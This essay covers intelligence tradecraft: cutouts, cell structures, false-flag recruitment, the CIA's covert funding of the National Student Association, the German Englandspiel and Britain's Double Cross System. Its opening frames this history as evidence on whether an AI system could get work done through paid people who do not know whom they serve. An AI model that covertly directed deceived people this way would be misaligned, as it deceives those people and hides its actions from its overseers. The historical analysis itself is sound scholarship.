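# Cutouts, compartmentalization and false-flag tasking in intelligence history, and what they imply for AI systems that use unwitting people

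## How intelligence services keep agents from knowing whom they serve

Intelligence services do much of their work through people who are not on their staff, and many of those people have not known whom they were working for or what the work was meant to achieve. Services keep them ignorant deliberately, because a person cannot sell a name he never learned or give it up under interrogation, and someone who believes he is doing something ordinary tends to look ordinary. AI systems can now message people and pay them for errands, and this history offers some evidence on whether such a system could get things done through people who did not know what they were serving, and for how long.

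The basic arrangement is a chain from principal to handler to agent. The principal, usually a state service, is the party whose purpose the operation serves. The handler, or case officer, gives the agent tasks and receives the results. The agent carries out the tasks but is not an officer of the service (so an FBI "special agent" is not an agent in this sense). A service may put a cutout between handler and agent, an intermediary who keeps two people from identifying each other. The U.S. Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the American intelligence agencies and reported in 1976, defines a cutout more loosely in its glossary, as anyone who conceals contact between members of a clandestine activity.

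People further down the chain know less about an operation's purpose. Those at the top know why they want a task done but may never learn the agent's name. The handler knows the task and at least part of the reason for it. The cutout can recognize both the handler and the agent but need not know what he carries between them, while the agent knows the cutout and the task. The cutout is therefore a risk as well as a protection, because he is the only person who can identify both the handler and the agent.

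### Four kinds of ignorance

An agent may not know who the employer is, what the task is for, what the act really is, or even that anything secret is going on. An agent can also know some of these things without knowing the others. Suppose a port authority clerk has access to shipping schedules that a foreign service wants.

A handler recruiting a clerk under a false flag claims to represent another country, organization or cause, presumably one the clerk likes better. The clerk knows he is copying confidential papers and has to hide it, but he is wrong about whom he is working for.

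Compartmentalization means dividing knowledge so that each person knows only what the task requires. Here the clerk may know which service pays him, but he cannot work out why it wants one column of figures for one pier every second Thursday. He can't tell whether it is planning something or just checking another agent's reports.

An intelligence service can use a front organization to keep an agent from knowing that he is doing secret work. For example, a clerk answers an advertisement from a shipping-research institute, which has an office and a letterhead, and writes it a monthly summary for a fee. Because he does not know that there is a secret, he is wrong about who employs him and why. A clerk recruited under a false flag is also wrong about his employer, but he knows that his work is secret and takes precautions.

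None of these devices alone hides from the agent what he is doing. In every version so far, the clerk knows he is handing over shipping figures. To hide that, the handler must lie about the task, for example by telling the clerk that the sealed packet he leaves at a hotel contains brochures when it contains stolen drawings.

An agent's behaviour depends partly on what he does not know. A false-flag agent guards the secret because he knows he is breaking the law. A clerk who thinks he is writing for a research institute has no reason to be discreet. He will mention the job to friends, keep the payment slips and answer a policeman's questions truthfully. The service benefits from his natural behaviour but cannot count on him to help keep the operation secret.

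In intelligence work, a person is "witting" if he knows that he is serving an intelligence service or another hidden principal, and "unwitting" if he does not. Neither word fits a false-flag agent very well. The U.S. Senate committee counted both witting and unwitting people as being in "operational use" if the CIA had directed them to do something, but not if it had merely listened to what they volunteered. Its examples show that the unwitting person can be almost anywhere in the chain. The CIA produced, subsidized or sponsored well over a thousand books before the end of 1967. Many came out through cultural organizations that it backed, and more often than not the author was unaware of the subsidy. Witting CIA assets prepared and wrote the *Penkovskiy Papers*, published in 1965, but the publisher who bought the rights did not know of any government interest in the book.

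### What one arrest can reveal

Dividing people up also limits the damage when one of them is caught. A small invented network shows how much it helps and how many more people it requires. In the first design, twenty agents report to one handler, who meets each of them alone. In the second, the same twenty are split into five cells of four. The members of a cell know one another, its leader also meets the cell's cutout, and each of the five cutouts meets the handler. The cell design takes 26 people instead of 21. In both designs, we assume that anyone arrested identifies everybody he can.

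| Person under arrest | One handler, twenty agents | Five cells of four, with cutouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 1 (the handler) | 3 (the rest of the cell) |
| Cell leader | no such person | 4 (three members, one cutout) |
| Cutout | no such person | 2 (one leader, the handler) |
| Handler | 20 | 5 (the cutouts) |

Cells do worse at the lowest level, where an ordinary member can give up three people, while an agent who meets only the handler can give up one. Averaged over everyone in the network, an arrest exposes about 3.1 people in the cell design and 1.9 in the handler-only design.

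Dividing a network into cells limits the damage from the worst single arrest, which exposes five people instead of twenty, and gives the network more time to react. With a single handler, police who arrest one agent and then the handler he names have identified the whole network in two arrests. In the cell network, they have to work from member to leader to cutout to handler, and then through the other four cutouts and the other four leaders, making twelve arrests before they can name everyone. If the first cutout hears of the trouble and leaves town, they get no further than the four agents in the first cell.

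The drawback of using cells is that messages take more steps. A report to the handler takes one step in the first design but three from an ordinary cell member, and a question from a member of one cell to a member of another takes six steps instead of two. Each step may mean another meeting for someone to watch or another day's delay. Researchers have since studied this trade-off quantitatively.

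### The National Student Association

The CIA's secret funding of the US National Student Association, which the U.S. Senate committee dates from 1952 to 1967, combined a front with a compartment. The Association was a real federation of American student governments that the CIA had not founded. After the Second World War the Soviet Union took the lead in organizing students internationally, and the Americans who wanted to compete had no money. The State Department and Congress both turned them down, and in 1952 the State Department sent them to the CIA. Under the agreement, the CIA would fund only the Association's international division, and only the president and the vice president for international affairs would know of the CIA's role. Each year, after the student elections, the CIA secretly briefed the new officers and obtained a secrecy agreement from them.

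Ramparts' *A Short Account of International Student Politics and the Cold War* (1967), the magazine article that exposed the arrangement, describes a somewhat wider circle that included other international staff, and explains how they were brought in. Former officers of the Association assessed the candidate, and the CIA ran a security check. A colleague then took him to lunch with an alumnus of the Association who, unknown to the candidate, was also a CIA officer. They told him that he ought to have certain information affecting national security, but that he must first sign an oath. He learned what the oath covered only after he had signed it. By the time he could object to the arrangement, he had already promised to keep quiet about it, and he believed that talking could bring severe legal penalties. In the office slang he was now "witty", and he could not acknowledge the relationship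 even to "non-witty" colleagues.

Everyone else went on as before, without knowing who was paying or that there was any secret. The Association's national and international departments were in different cities until 1960, which helped keep them from finding out. *Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups* (Warner, 1999), an internal CIA history declassified in 2023, describes "witting leadership cadres" who dealt on the CIA's behalf with "unwitting memberships and colleagues". Most of what the unwitting members did was what it appeared to be, such as going to real conferences and running real exchange programmes.

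That was not true of every student. The U.S. Senate committee found that the CIA had sponsored over 250 students to attend youth festivals in Moscow, Vienna and Helsinki, and had used them for missions such as reporting on Soviet and Third World personalities. The CIA instructed one student, recruited for the 1957 Moscow festival, to report on Soviet counterintelligence measures and buy a piece of Soviet-made equipment. Dennis Shaul, a former president of the Association, admitted the funding but denied that the CIA had used students to spy, according to the San Gabriel Valley Tribune's *Ex-Pomona Student Revealed CIA Aid* (1967). The committee's account is more reliable on this point because it drew on CIA documents.

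The CIA also used cutouts to pass the money. It gave to small funds whose official addresses were usually law offices. Those funds gave to more respectable foundations, which gave to the Association. Ramparts put the grants from one of these foundations, the Foundation for Youth and Student Affairs in New York, at $292,753.60 for the year to October 1966. Another, the Independence Foundation in Boston, gave $256,493.33 for international programmes between 1962 and 1965.

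Maintaining this cover took constant work. The CIA's *The Secret Alliance*, Warner's chapter on the Association, reports that the subsidy made up most of the Association's budget. The international vice president regularly had to explain how a student organization could afford so much travel, and why such generous foundations would pay for nothing at home. Members of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group, read the Association's annual reports and publicly concluded that it must be taking covert government money. They were right, but such suspicions had not ended the arrangement.

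The trouble began in the fundraising office, where Michael Wood, a former civil rights worker, became the Association's director of development in 1965. He should have been told the secret when he was appointed, but witting staff and their CIA contacts judged him politically unreliable and kept it from him, so he could not make sense of his job. He told Ramparts that colleagues sent off perfunctory proposals for grants that often ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the president, Philip Sherburne, negotiated with foundations without him. After six months he told Sherburne he would resign unless he got full responsibility for fundraising. In March 1966 Sherburne took him to lunch and said that the Association had relationships with certain government agencies. Wood asked whether he meant the CIA, and Sherburne nodded. The Ramparts article mentions no oath on this occasion, only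 Sherburne's hope that Wood would keep the conversation secret.

Sherburne seems to have had several reasons. He did not want to lose Wood, and he wanted a friend outside the circle to discuss the matter with. He had also already resolved to get the Association out of the relationship if he could. The CIA history adds that he was about to travel to Southeast Asia and needed peace in the office, and suggests that telling Wood may also have been "something of an emotional release". Someone who had been drinking, probably Wood or Sherburne, also told another student leader, Ed Schwartz, a few months before Schwartz became vice president for national affairs. When the CIA tried to trace that leak in September 1966, Sherburne and his successor claimed to know nothing about it.

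Wood lost his post that autumn. The Harvard Crimson reported in February 1967 that his colleagues had delayed dismissing him for fear of ruining his draft deferment, and let him go once they learned that he was unfit for service. He then took the story to the magazine. He had learned of the relationship from a witting officer of the Association, though the CIA had chosen to exclude him from the secret. The U.S. Senate committee's footnote conflates the two people when it says that a witting officer revealed the relationship to the press.

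Wood's word alone might not have been enough. But Congressman Wright Patman, who was investigating the use of foundations as tax dodges, had named eight of the CIA's funds in 1964, and several foundations had filled in their tax forms wrongly, which left payments from those funds in public files. The reporters found that the Rabb Foundation of Boston had received $6,000 from one of Patman's eight and had given the Association $6,000 in the same year. The CIA had run many clients through the same funds and foundations, so, as with the single handler with twenty agents, anyone who identified one fund could trace the rest. An internal study warned in October 1966, in the words of the CIA history, that "every grant led to every other". The warning came late partly because the CIA was itself compartmentalized, and neither the office that managed the funding cover nor the group that reviewed covert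 projects had enough of the facts to see how exposed the network was until it was too late to repair it.

On 14 February 1967 the State Department confirmed the funding. President Johnson appointed a committee, and on 29 March he accepted its recommendation that no federal agency should give covert support to American educational or private voluntary organizations. The Association's officers at first told their staff that the story was false, then called another meeting to admit it was true. In a statement that Ramparts printed with the article, Wood listed four people from the Association's international side who he said had known nothing about the CIA. He feared they would be blamed along with everyone else.

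## German control of British agents in the Netherlands, 1942–1944 (the Englandspiel)

The CIA knew where the National Student Association's money came from, though most of the students did not. In the occupied Netherlands during the Second World War, the principal, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), was itself deceived. Britain had created SOE in July 1940 to stir up sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. SOE thought it was building a secret army among the Dutch, but German officers were writing the radio messages it received, and Dutch policemen in German service were meeting the agents it sent. The Germans called the operation North Pole, or the *Englandspiel* (England Game).

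Major Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, and Joseph Schreieder of the security police ran the Englandspiel. Giskes wrote the messages and chose the places for parachute drops. Schreieder made the arrests and questioned the prisoners, because the Abwehr had no power to arrest civilians in the Netherlands. Both men later published memoirs, which should be read with some care. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note comparing the two books with original Abwehr papers, quotes both men on the same drop in March 1942. Giskes describes a thin crescent moon among clouds, while Schreieder describes a moon so bright that they could drive without lights.

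### The capture of Huub Lauwers

The Germans had broken into British ciphers before they caught their first SOE radio operator. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, which draws on the Dutch historian Loe de Jong, they arrested Hans Zomer, a radio operator for the British foreign intelligence service MI6, in August 1941. He had kept old messages in both cipher and plain text. The cipher rearranged the letters of a message twice, each time using a key word or phrase, so each letter remained as common as in ordinary writing. SOE had taken over its system from MI6, and Englandspiel.eu dates the German code expert Ernst May's success with SOE's messages to February 1942.

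To impersonate an operator, the Germans needed both his cipher and his security check, a prearranged feature of his messages whose absence signalled capture. When they made a captured MI6 operator, Willem van der Reyden, send a message, he left out his check and MI6 broke off contact. Giskes claims in his memoir that he only heard about this arrest. Schreieder says Giskes interviewed the prisoner and waited the next day for London's answer. The CIA analyst found support for Schreieder's account in the Abwehr papers and concluded that Giskes was lying to protect Van der Reyden, who was still alive.

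SOE had parachuted Huub Lauwers into the Netherlands in November 1941 with Thijs Taconis, who was to recruit saboteurs. They wore identical clothes and carried obviously forged identity cards and silver coins that were no longer valid. Because of a faulty switch in the transmitter, Lauwers did not make radio contact with London until 3 January 1942. By then Taconis was getting to know people who trusted George Ridderhof, an Abwehr informer. Ridderhof reported that London would drop weapons. Giskes did not believe him and replied that he could go to the North Pole with his story, so the operation became known as North Pole. The weapons arrived, and on 6 March the Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague with three enciphered messages on him.

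SOE had told Lauwers that if he was captured, he could after a while agree to work for his captors, provided that he left out his security check. London would then know he was under German control and could use his radio to mislead the Germans. His check was a deliberate mistake at every sixteenth letter, or at some multiple of sixteen. The Germans knew that British operators used checks, so he invented a false one for them, misspelling "stop" as "step" or "stip".

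He first sent the three messages from his pocket, which he had enciphered before his capture with the real security check. TracesOfWar dates his first message under German direction, sent without the check, to 19 March. Time's *Operation North Pole*, a 1953 review of Giskes's memoir, dates the decisive transmission to 15 March, which may be when he sent the older messages.

MI6, which then received SOE's radio traffic, noticed that the security check was missing and told SOE. Lauwers had included the check in all 17 messages he sent before his capture. But Major Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch Section, blamed its absence on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed sending an agent but let a supply drop go ahead.

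Lauwers took the postponement as a sign that London had understood him. The supplies were meagre and included no transmitter, which seemed to confirm it. Then, on the night of 27 March, SOE dropped an agent, Nol Baatsen, to a reception party that included Ridderhof. Lauwers refused to continue until Giskes promised again that the Germans would not execute captured agents. He still believed that the British were running a deception of their own, which made it easier to keep transmitting.

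London's handling of Han Jordaan, whom the Germans caught that May, was worse. A German operator sent the first message in his name, without his security check. London replied by ordering Jordaan to teach another operator to use a security check and reminding him not to forget his own. The Germans now knew that his check was missing, and Jordaan more or less had to tell them what it was.

### The reception parties

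From May 1942, London announced new agents over the captured radios and relied on a reception party to mark each drop zone with lights. The party was usually Leo Poos and Marten Slagter, Dutch policemen who worked for Schreieder. The agents had orders to obey the reception party and took the policemen for resisters. They told them about their contacts, and at least one agent handed over a pistol on request, before the policemen handcuffed them.

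The interrogators told each prisoner that London had betrayed him, and led him to think he was the first SOE agent they had caught. To convince him of the betrayal, they described his instructors and the colour of a classroom wall, details they had learned from earlier prisoners. A man who believed this had little reason to hold out. Ben Ubbink gave up his security check after five days because he wanted to live and assumed that London had already given everything away.

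Arriving operators brought radios and codes, so the Germans could add channels. SOE also equipped an operator who did not exist. It told two agents, both already in prison, to recruit someone in the province of Limburg. The Germans, posing as the agents, reported that they had found a reliable man, and a German policeman operated the set that SOE supplied for this invented recruit. By the end of October 1942 there were 12 channels. *Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002), a review of M. R. D. Foot's *SOE in the Low Countries*, gives a total of 18 transmitters, presumably counting every set the Germans used during the operation.

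London expected an army with this much equipment to act. In August 1942 the Germans staged an attack on their own radio station at Kootwijk by firing blanks for a few minutes, and reported that the saboteurs had run into a minefield. Dutch newspapers carried the story the next day, and the British decorated Taconis, who had been a prisoner for five months. A year later the Abwehr blew up an old barge full of scrapped aircraft in Rotterdam and reported it as the sinking of a German ship.

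Giskes also sent an unwitting cutout to London, a Dutch sergeant named Knoppers. Ridderhof, posing as a resister, arranged for him to travel to England with reports from the supposed SOE organization. Knoppers thought he was going to collect instructions from the Dutch government in exile and did not know that Giskes and Schreieder had written the reports. He had no useful information to give, but Seymour Bingham, who had replaced Blizard, saw his arrival as confirmation that all was well.

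### Dutch resisters who thought they were serving London

The radios also gave German informers a way to convince people that they worked for London. The most successful informer was Anton van der Waals, a Dutchman employed by Schreieder. At the end of 1942, calling himself Anton de Wilde, he approached people around Koos Vorrink, the leader of the Dutch social democrats. He introduced himself with a photograph of the daughter of a journalist living in London, the same photograph a real SOE agent had used.

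Vorrink's circle asked for an announcement on Radio Oranje, the exiled government's broadcasts from London, as further proof. The Germans requested it over one of their captured channels, and London obliged. Van der Waals then said that London wanted the names of the National Committee, the leaders of a kind of underground provisional government. London had in fact asked for them over a captured operator's radio. Vorrink gave the names, and on 1 and 2 April 1943 the Germans arrested the people concerned. TracesOfWar attributes more than 150 arrests to van der Waals's infiltration of groups through Vorrink. Abwehr reports from March 1943 also describe the operation, so this part of the story does not depend on memoirs.

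This was false-flag recruitment, even though the resisters had asked London to vouch for its supposed representative and London had done so. The check failed because the Germans controlled communications between the resisters and London.

The deception spread to Belgium and France. London ordered the captured agent Jan Kist to contact a Belgian group, Dienst Wim. Van der Waals then infiltrated the group by posing as Kist's friend. Two other informers posed as Kist and a companion and obtained an address in Paris from SOE. According to TracesOfWar, this led the Germans into the Prosper network, a resistance group in France.

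### The warnings

A missing security check was meant to warn SOE that an agent had been captured, and its staff saw this warning repeatedly. Gerard van Hemert, captured in July 1942, refused to give up his check. London noted on his telegrams that it was missing but stayed in contact. Weak transmitters and bad reception garbled many messages, so a missing check could be an accident. SOE also had little faith in the checks and judged messages mainly by their content, which Giskes had made convincing. The staff looked into each omission separately, so nobody followed an operator's record over time.

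MI6 responded better than SOE to missing security checks. In October 1942 the Germans arrested its agent Pieter Niermeyer after finding his address on a newly dropped SOE agent who was bringing him money and an identity card. When they tried to use his radio without the check, MI6 broke contact, as it had with Van der Reyden. The warning could work if the people receiving it were willing to lose a radio channel. With Niermeyer's arrest, London also lost one of its last sources in the country outside the Englandspiel.

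Lauwers later claimed to have sent plainer warnings, working the letters of "caught" into his transmissions and, in August 1942, hiding the words "worked with Jerry" among the meaningless letters that padded a message. De Jong attributed London's silence to the division of labour there. Young radio operators wrote down groups of letters, and other people deciphered them, probably ignoring the padding and treating odd groups as mistakes. The section in charge of the agent then received a cleaned-up text. This is plausible, but MI6 burned SOE's telegrams after the war, so nobody can now confirm that Lauwers sent the words. The missing security checks are better supported, because Richard Dobson, a later head of the Dutch Section, acknowledged in August 1945 that telegrams had arrived without them.

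Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, recalls in his memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide*, that the Dutch agents made no coding mistakes. He says agents in every other country did, as people in hiding will, and that his staff spent much of their time trying to read the faulty messages. Marks suspected that German cryptographers were doing the Dutch coding in comfort. He claims that he tested this by sending a deliberately garbled message that an ordinary agent could not have deciphered, and that the reply showed someone had read it.

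Marks dates his written warning to January 1943. By his account, his superior told him not to discuss it, and nobody informed the Dutch Section. The Independent's *Thursday Book*, a review of the memoir, points out that he was only 22, spoke no Dutch and had no field experience. SOE also had reasons not to want the news. Rotman's *Chef de Codage* describes an established intelligence service that resented SOE and worked against it in Whitehall, and The Spectator (1998) blamed the disaster on SOE's fear for its own survival. But Marks's memoir appeared 55 years after the events, and without the telegrams nobody can repeat his analysis. His account fits what the Germans were doing, but his word is most of the evidence for the test and the order to keep quiet.

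The Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on these flights, a loss rate of more than 10 per cent, compared with the normal 1 to 3 per cent. Crews reached the drop zones unopposed, delivered their cargo and came under fire on the way home. The RAF stopped the flights in 1943 to save bombers, but the Dutch Section went on trusting the organization on the ground.

Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, who represented the Dutch side in the planning, refused at the end of May 1943 to provide any more agents because none had come back. He had repeatedly asked for George Jambroes, the leader of the secret army, to come and report. Giskes replied that Jambroes was indispensable, and later that he had died in a firefight. Jambroes's successor was supposedly killed in France. De Bruijne might have acted sooner with more information, but SOE gave him only summaries of the telegrams, without the security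 checks, and he may not have known what a check was.

On 23 June 1943 De Bruijne, who was already suspicious, received a message smuggled out by a prisoner, Pieter Dourlein, reporting that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists. The message was confusingly worded, and its mention of Haaren, the site of the prison, probably meant nothing to him. He concluded that the Germans had caught some agents but that the organization was intact. In September, Bingham sent a man by way of northern France without telling the network, presumably to avoid another reception party. The man spent a few weeks in the Netherlands and could not work out what was happening.

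MI6, the codes office, the RAF and de Bruijne each had part of the evidence, but compartmentalization inside the principal's own government kept people from combining it, as happened with the CIA's funding cover 20 years later.

### The escape and the end of the game

Dourlein and Ubbink escaped from Haaren on the night of 29 August 1943. They squeezed through the windows above their cell doors, hid until after midnight and climbed down a rope of bed straps during a thunderstorm. At Schreieder's suggestion, Giskes radioed London that the Gestapo had caught two agents, turned them and sent them towards England as spies. This gave London reason to distrust the true account of the operation that the two men would bring.

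Dourlein and Ubbink reached Bern in November and told the Dutch military attaché that the entire organization was in German hands. De Bruijne believed them, but Bingham did not. When they arrived in London on 1 February 1944, the British arrested them. Ubbink contradicted himself on some details, and both men defended Frans van Bilsen, who had sheltered them and taken them across the Belgian border. London had received a false warning that van Bilsen worked for the Germans, and a Dutch resistance group had shot him on 19 January on the same suspicion. Dourlein and Ubbink spent part of May and June in Brixton prison, and the Dutch navy demoted both. Dourlein later received the Netherlands' highest decoration.

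According to TracesOfWar, the Germans realized the game was nearly over when, on 5 February 1944, they arrested a Dutch agent carrying old messages. The papers that the CIA examined suggest they knew earlier. On 24 November 1943, after three more prisoners had escaped, Giskes reported that the prospects for his remaining 11 radio circuits were practically hopeless. He had also guessed correctly, though on poor evidence, that Dourlein and Ubbink were in Switzerland.

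On 1 April 1944 he sent London an uncoded farewell in mock business English. He complained that the British were trying to do business in the Netherlands without their sole agent, and promised future visitors the same reception as before. In his memoir, he wrote that the message went out on several circuits that day. In his report of 12 April, he recorded one transmission on 1 April, one on the 3rd and an incomplete one on the 4th, before London refused further contact. Judd gives 15 months for the whole affair, which fits the period when London was sending agents, from March 1942 to May 1943, but the radio exchanges lasted about two years.

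Giskes had wanted to add that the prisoners were alive, but his superiors forbade it. His promise to Lauwers did not protect them once other German officials took charge. Guards shot seven of the prisoners at Rawicz in Poland in April 1944. In September the SS killed 40 Dutch agents and seven British commandos at the Mauthausen concentration camp, by shooting them or working them to death.

A common count is 54 captured SOE agents, of whom 50 died. TracesOfWar names 51 people whom SOE sent and the Germans caught, starting with Lauwers and Taconis. Four of them survived the war: Lauwers, Dourlein, Ubbink and Trix Terwindt, whom SOE had dropped for the service that helped shot-down airmen escape. Van der Reyden also survived, but he belonged to MI6. The Germans held agents of both SOE and MI6 at Haaren, so the two counts probably differ because sources disagree about which agents to count as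 SOE's. De Jong's figure of 130 dead must include Dutch resisters.

### Betrayal or incompetence

So many warnings were ignored that people suspected someone in London had sacrificed the agents on purpose. German interrogators had been telling prisoners this since 1942. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry of 1947 to 1952 did not end the argument. The Spectator (1953) wrote that the inquiry had left the matter a mystery, "not without a suspicion of treachery" at SOE headquarters. According to TracesOfWar, the inquiry blamed British blunders, and its chairman considered deliberate sacrifice a horrendous accusation. The British had kept their secret archives closed, so the Dutch could neither find proof of treachery nor rule it out.

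Foot, who later had full access to the surviving official papers, concluded that good German police work had caught the agents, helped by British and Dutch incompetence in London. *Dossier Nordpol*, Wolters's Amsterdam doctoral thesis (2003), reopened the question and offered an alternative explanation. TracesOfWar counts him among the supporters of the theory of British foul play, and rejects his argument that nobody in London could have foreseen what would happen to the agents. The laws of war allowed the Germans to execute spies and saboteurs, and Britain executed some German ones.

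Foot's explanation is more convincing than the betrayal theory. In one version of that theory, the agents died to draw attention away from the real invasion site, but the Allies had not chosen a site in 1942. In another, they died to tie down German troops, but there is no sign that Germany sent extra troops because of the game. SOE also had no authority to attempt a deception, which would have been a job for the committee then running captured German spies in Britain. German radio games in Belgium and France succeeded for months despite missing checks, and van der Mandele, citing Foot, notes that other SOE sections were just as oblivious to the warnings. He suggests that psychologists would call this tunnel vision. Judd sees the same reluctance to believe the worst among the Germans, who never discovered what Britain was doing with their own spies.

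The burned telegrams leave some room for doubt, though MI6 destroyed SOE's exchanges with agents in every country, not only the Netherlands. Later events also point to incompetence. When SOE started again in the Netherlands in 1944, it dropped agents without reception parties. According to The Independent, Giskes's men still caught two of them, but this time London understood the agents' deliberate mistakes as a warning.

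## Britain's control of German spies, 1940–1945 (the Double Cross System)

While Giskes was radioing London in the names of captured agents, British officers were doing much the same to his colleagues in Hamburg, Paris and Madrid, and they continued until the end of the war. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, ran the operation through double agents, people the British controlled but the Germans believed were theirs. In *MI5 in World War II*, Andrew counts 120 German agents whom MI5 turned.

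*The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is the fullest insider account. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that approved the agents' messages. He wrote the book as an internal report in the summer of 1945, with access to all the files. But he was describing his own success, and he says he wanted it published partly to restore public confidence in the secret services.

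### SNOW and the parachutists

The system began with Arthur Owens, a Welsh-born electrical engineer whom MI5 called SNOW. He had offered his services to both sides before the war, and the Abwehr thought he had about a dozen sub-agents in Britain, most or all of them probably imaginary. The police detained him on 4 September 1939. He told them where he had hidden his German transmitter, and MI5 installed it in his cell at Wandsworth Prison and had him radio Hamburg.

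In the autumn of 1940 the Germans sent new spies to prepare for an invasion and relied on SNOW to help them. More than 25 agents landed in Britain between September and November, mostly by parachute or small boat. They had about £200 each, poor clothing and radios that hardly any of them could have made work without British technicians. The Abwehr had forged their identity cards using information from SNOW, so the cards helped MI5 recognize the agents.

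MI5 could use a parachutist as a double agent only if it caught him almost at once, very few people saw the arrest, he agreed to cooperate, and MI5 understood his code well enough to satisfy Hamburg. An agent whom MI5 called SUMMER landed on 6 September 1940 and met these conditions. The Germans asked SNOW by radio to find him somewhere to stay. SNOW's supposed assistant, a reformed petty criminal whom MI5 called BISCUIT, reported that he had taken SUMMER in and nursed him, when SUMMER was actually at an interrogation camp. SUMMER betrayed a friend who was due to follow him, in return for MI5's promise to spare the friend's life. The friend became TATE, who exchanged messages with Hamburg from October 1940 until the day before the city fell in May 1945.

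The British executed some of the others. Masterman says MI5 opposed this where it could, because a live spy could still be consulted for information, but the Germans would have found it odd if every one of their agents had landed safely.

### What the agents could report

The Germans would soon stop trusting an agent who sent them nothing true, so someone had to decide which facts to give them. MI5 did not want to do this alone, because if it gave away the location of an aircraft factory and the Germans bombed it, MI5 could hardly expect to go on running agents. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee (XX, a double cross) met every week to weigh the possible harm of each release against the possible benefit. It answered to the directors of intelligence, and every message needed written approval. The committee also compared the agents' reports to make sure they did not contradict one another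 on anything the Germans could check, or resemble one another too closely.

An MI5 case officer ran each agent and was supposed to know his affairs well enough to say, for example, that he ought to be complaining about money this week. If the Germans asked an agent to look at factories in Wolverhampton, he went there if he could, or someone went for him, so that he reported what a nervous spy would really have seen. If they pressed him about troops in East Anglia, he might say he had heard rumours of movements in Scotland and offer to go there instead, and the Germans usually agreed.

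The agents sent true but harmless reports for months or years before telling most of their lies, so that the Germans would trust them. They also sent important facts too late to be useful. In one letter, an agent reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, but the British arranged for it to arrive after them. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the Germans replied that they were sorry it was late but that the agent's last reports had been "magnificent".

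### How complete the control was

Masterman claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". He limited the claim to the years between the fall of France in June 1940 and the return of British armies to France in 1944, when few people could enter Britain. He also limited it to agents. The Germans still had aerial photographs, intercepted radio traffic, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies, and some of them bought reports from uncontrolled sources abroad, such as OSTRO in Lisbon.

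MI5 was slow to believe that it controlled all the German spies in Britain. The Germans told one recruit, HITTITE, to order late breakfasts at the Regent Palace Hotel in London and wait for someone to approach him, which suggested that they had people in London whom MI5 had not found. For a long time MI5 wrote every message on the assumption that undiscovered spies might contradict it. According to *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, a post on the sceptical history blog Coldspur, T. A. Robertson, the head of the MI5 section that ran the double agents, reported on 15 July 1942 that MI5 controlled all the active networks the Abwehr had deployed in Britain. Masterman later thought that MI5's caution had wasted opportunities.

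At least one spy escaped capture. Jan Willem Ter Braak, a Dutchman whose real name was Engelbertus Fukken, landed by parachute in Buckinghamshire around the beginning of November 1940. Someone found the parachute, but he had already gone to Cambridge, where he rented a room and an office and said he worked for a Dutch newspaper in London. His landlord told the official responsible for foreigners about him, and the police assumed he would register before long. In January the Food Office queried his ration card, which the Abwehr had made using false details SNOW had supplied, and he moved to another address in Cambridge. By the end of March he had run out of money, and he shot himself in an air-raid shelter. An electrician found his body on 1 April 1941.

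Masterman thought that Ter Braak never managed to contact the Germans, but other accounts say he transmitted until his batteries ran down around Christmas and then wrote letters in invisible ink. Coldspur distrusts the official version and suspects British counter-intelligence of questionable conduct in the case. If Ter Braak did report for two months, MI5's control had a gap that winter. The gap was probably small, since nobody sent him more money and he had one shilling and ninepence when he died. But MI5 was also lucky, because he was free for five months in a city where a landlord and a government office had both noticed him.

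### GARBO's invented network

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who had come out of the civil war hating both fascism and communism, deceived the Germans from the start. In 1941 he offered to spy for the British, who turned him down three times. He then went to the Abwehr in Madrid, posing as a fanatical pro-Nazi official who was about to travel to London. They gave him secret ink, £600 and instructions to recruit a network there. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports from a guidebook, reference works and magazines. He had never seen Britain and got details wrong, but the Germans did not query his claim that there were men in Glasgow who "would do anything for a litre of wine".

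The British intercepted reports about the agent they later named GARBO and at first hunted for him as a real spy. They brought him to London in April 1942 and paired him with a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris. The two men wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, then moved to radio in August 1943.

Harris counted 27 invented sub-agents and Andrew 28. Harris's figure is probably better, since he helped invent them. The sub-agents included a Venezuelan in Glasgow, an indiscreet American sergeant and the Welsh leader of a fascist group called the Brothers of the Aryan World Order. The Germans wanted someone to look at the Isle of Wight, which an outsider could hardly have entered, so GARBO sent them an adventure story about a young man sneaking in. They liked it and thought more highly of him afterwards.

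Invented agents had advantages over real ones. They could not get drunk, change sides or fall in love, and they could take the blame for mistakes. GARBO's invented agent in Liverpool could not have missed a fleet that was about to leave, so the Germans were told that he had fallen ill. Later they were told that he had died. A local newspaper carried his obituary, and the Germans agreed to pay his widow a pension. Masterman concluded that imaginary agents were on the whole better for deception, although he thought that an agent who kept close to the truth was best for most other purposes.

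In the end, MI5 needed little from Pujol to run the network. After his supposed arrest in 1944, his imaginary deputy took over, and during the last months MI5 officers sent messages in English directly to German intelligence from a transmitter in their own office. The Germans were paying for a network in which every agent was fictional.

Masterman puts German payments to the whole double-agent system between 1940 and 1945 at about £85,000. Popular accounts often say that GARBO alone received $340,000, but at the wartime exchange rate of about four dollars to the pound, that is almost exactly Masterman's total, which has probably been mistaken for GARBO's share. MI5 used the payments as a rough measure of how far the Germans trusted each agent.

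### The messages around D-Day

The Allies wanted the Germans to expect the main attack near Calais, and to keep expecting it after the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944. They invented an army group under General George Patton in south-east England, with 11 non-existent divisions, and supported the deception with dummy equipment, false radio traffic and reports from several double agents.

GARBO sent more than 500 messages between January 1944 and the Normandy landings. To protect his reputation with the Germans, the British let him send a real warning too late to be of use. He told Madrid to listen at 3 a.m. on 6 June, but no one answered until about 8 a.m. By then the troops were ashore, so he could add more true details without harming the operation. He complained bitterly about the German operators' negligence.

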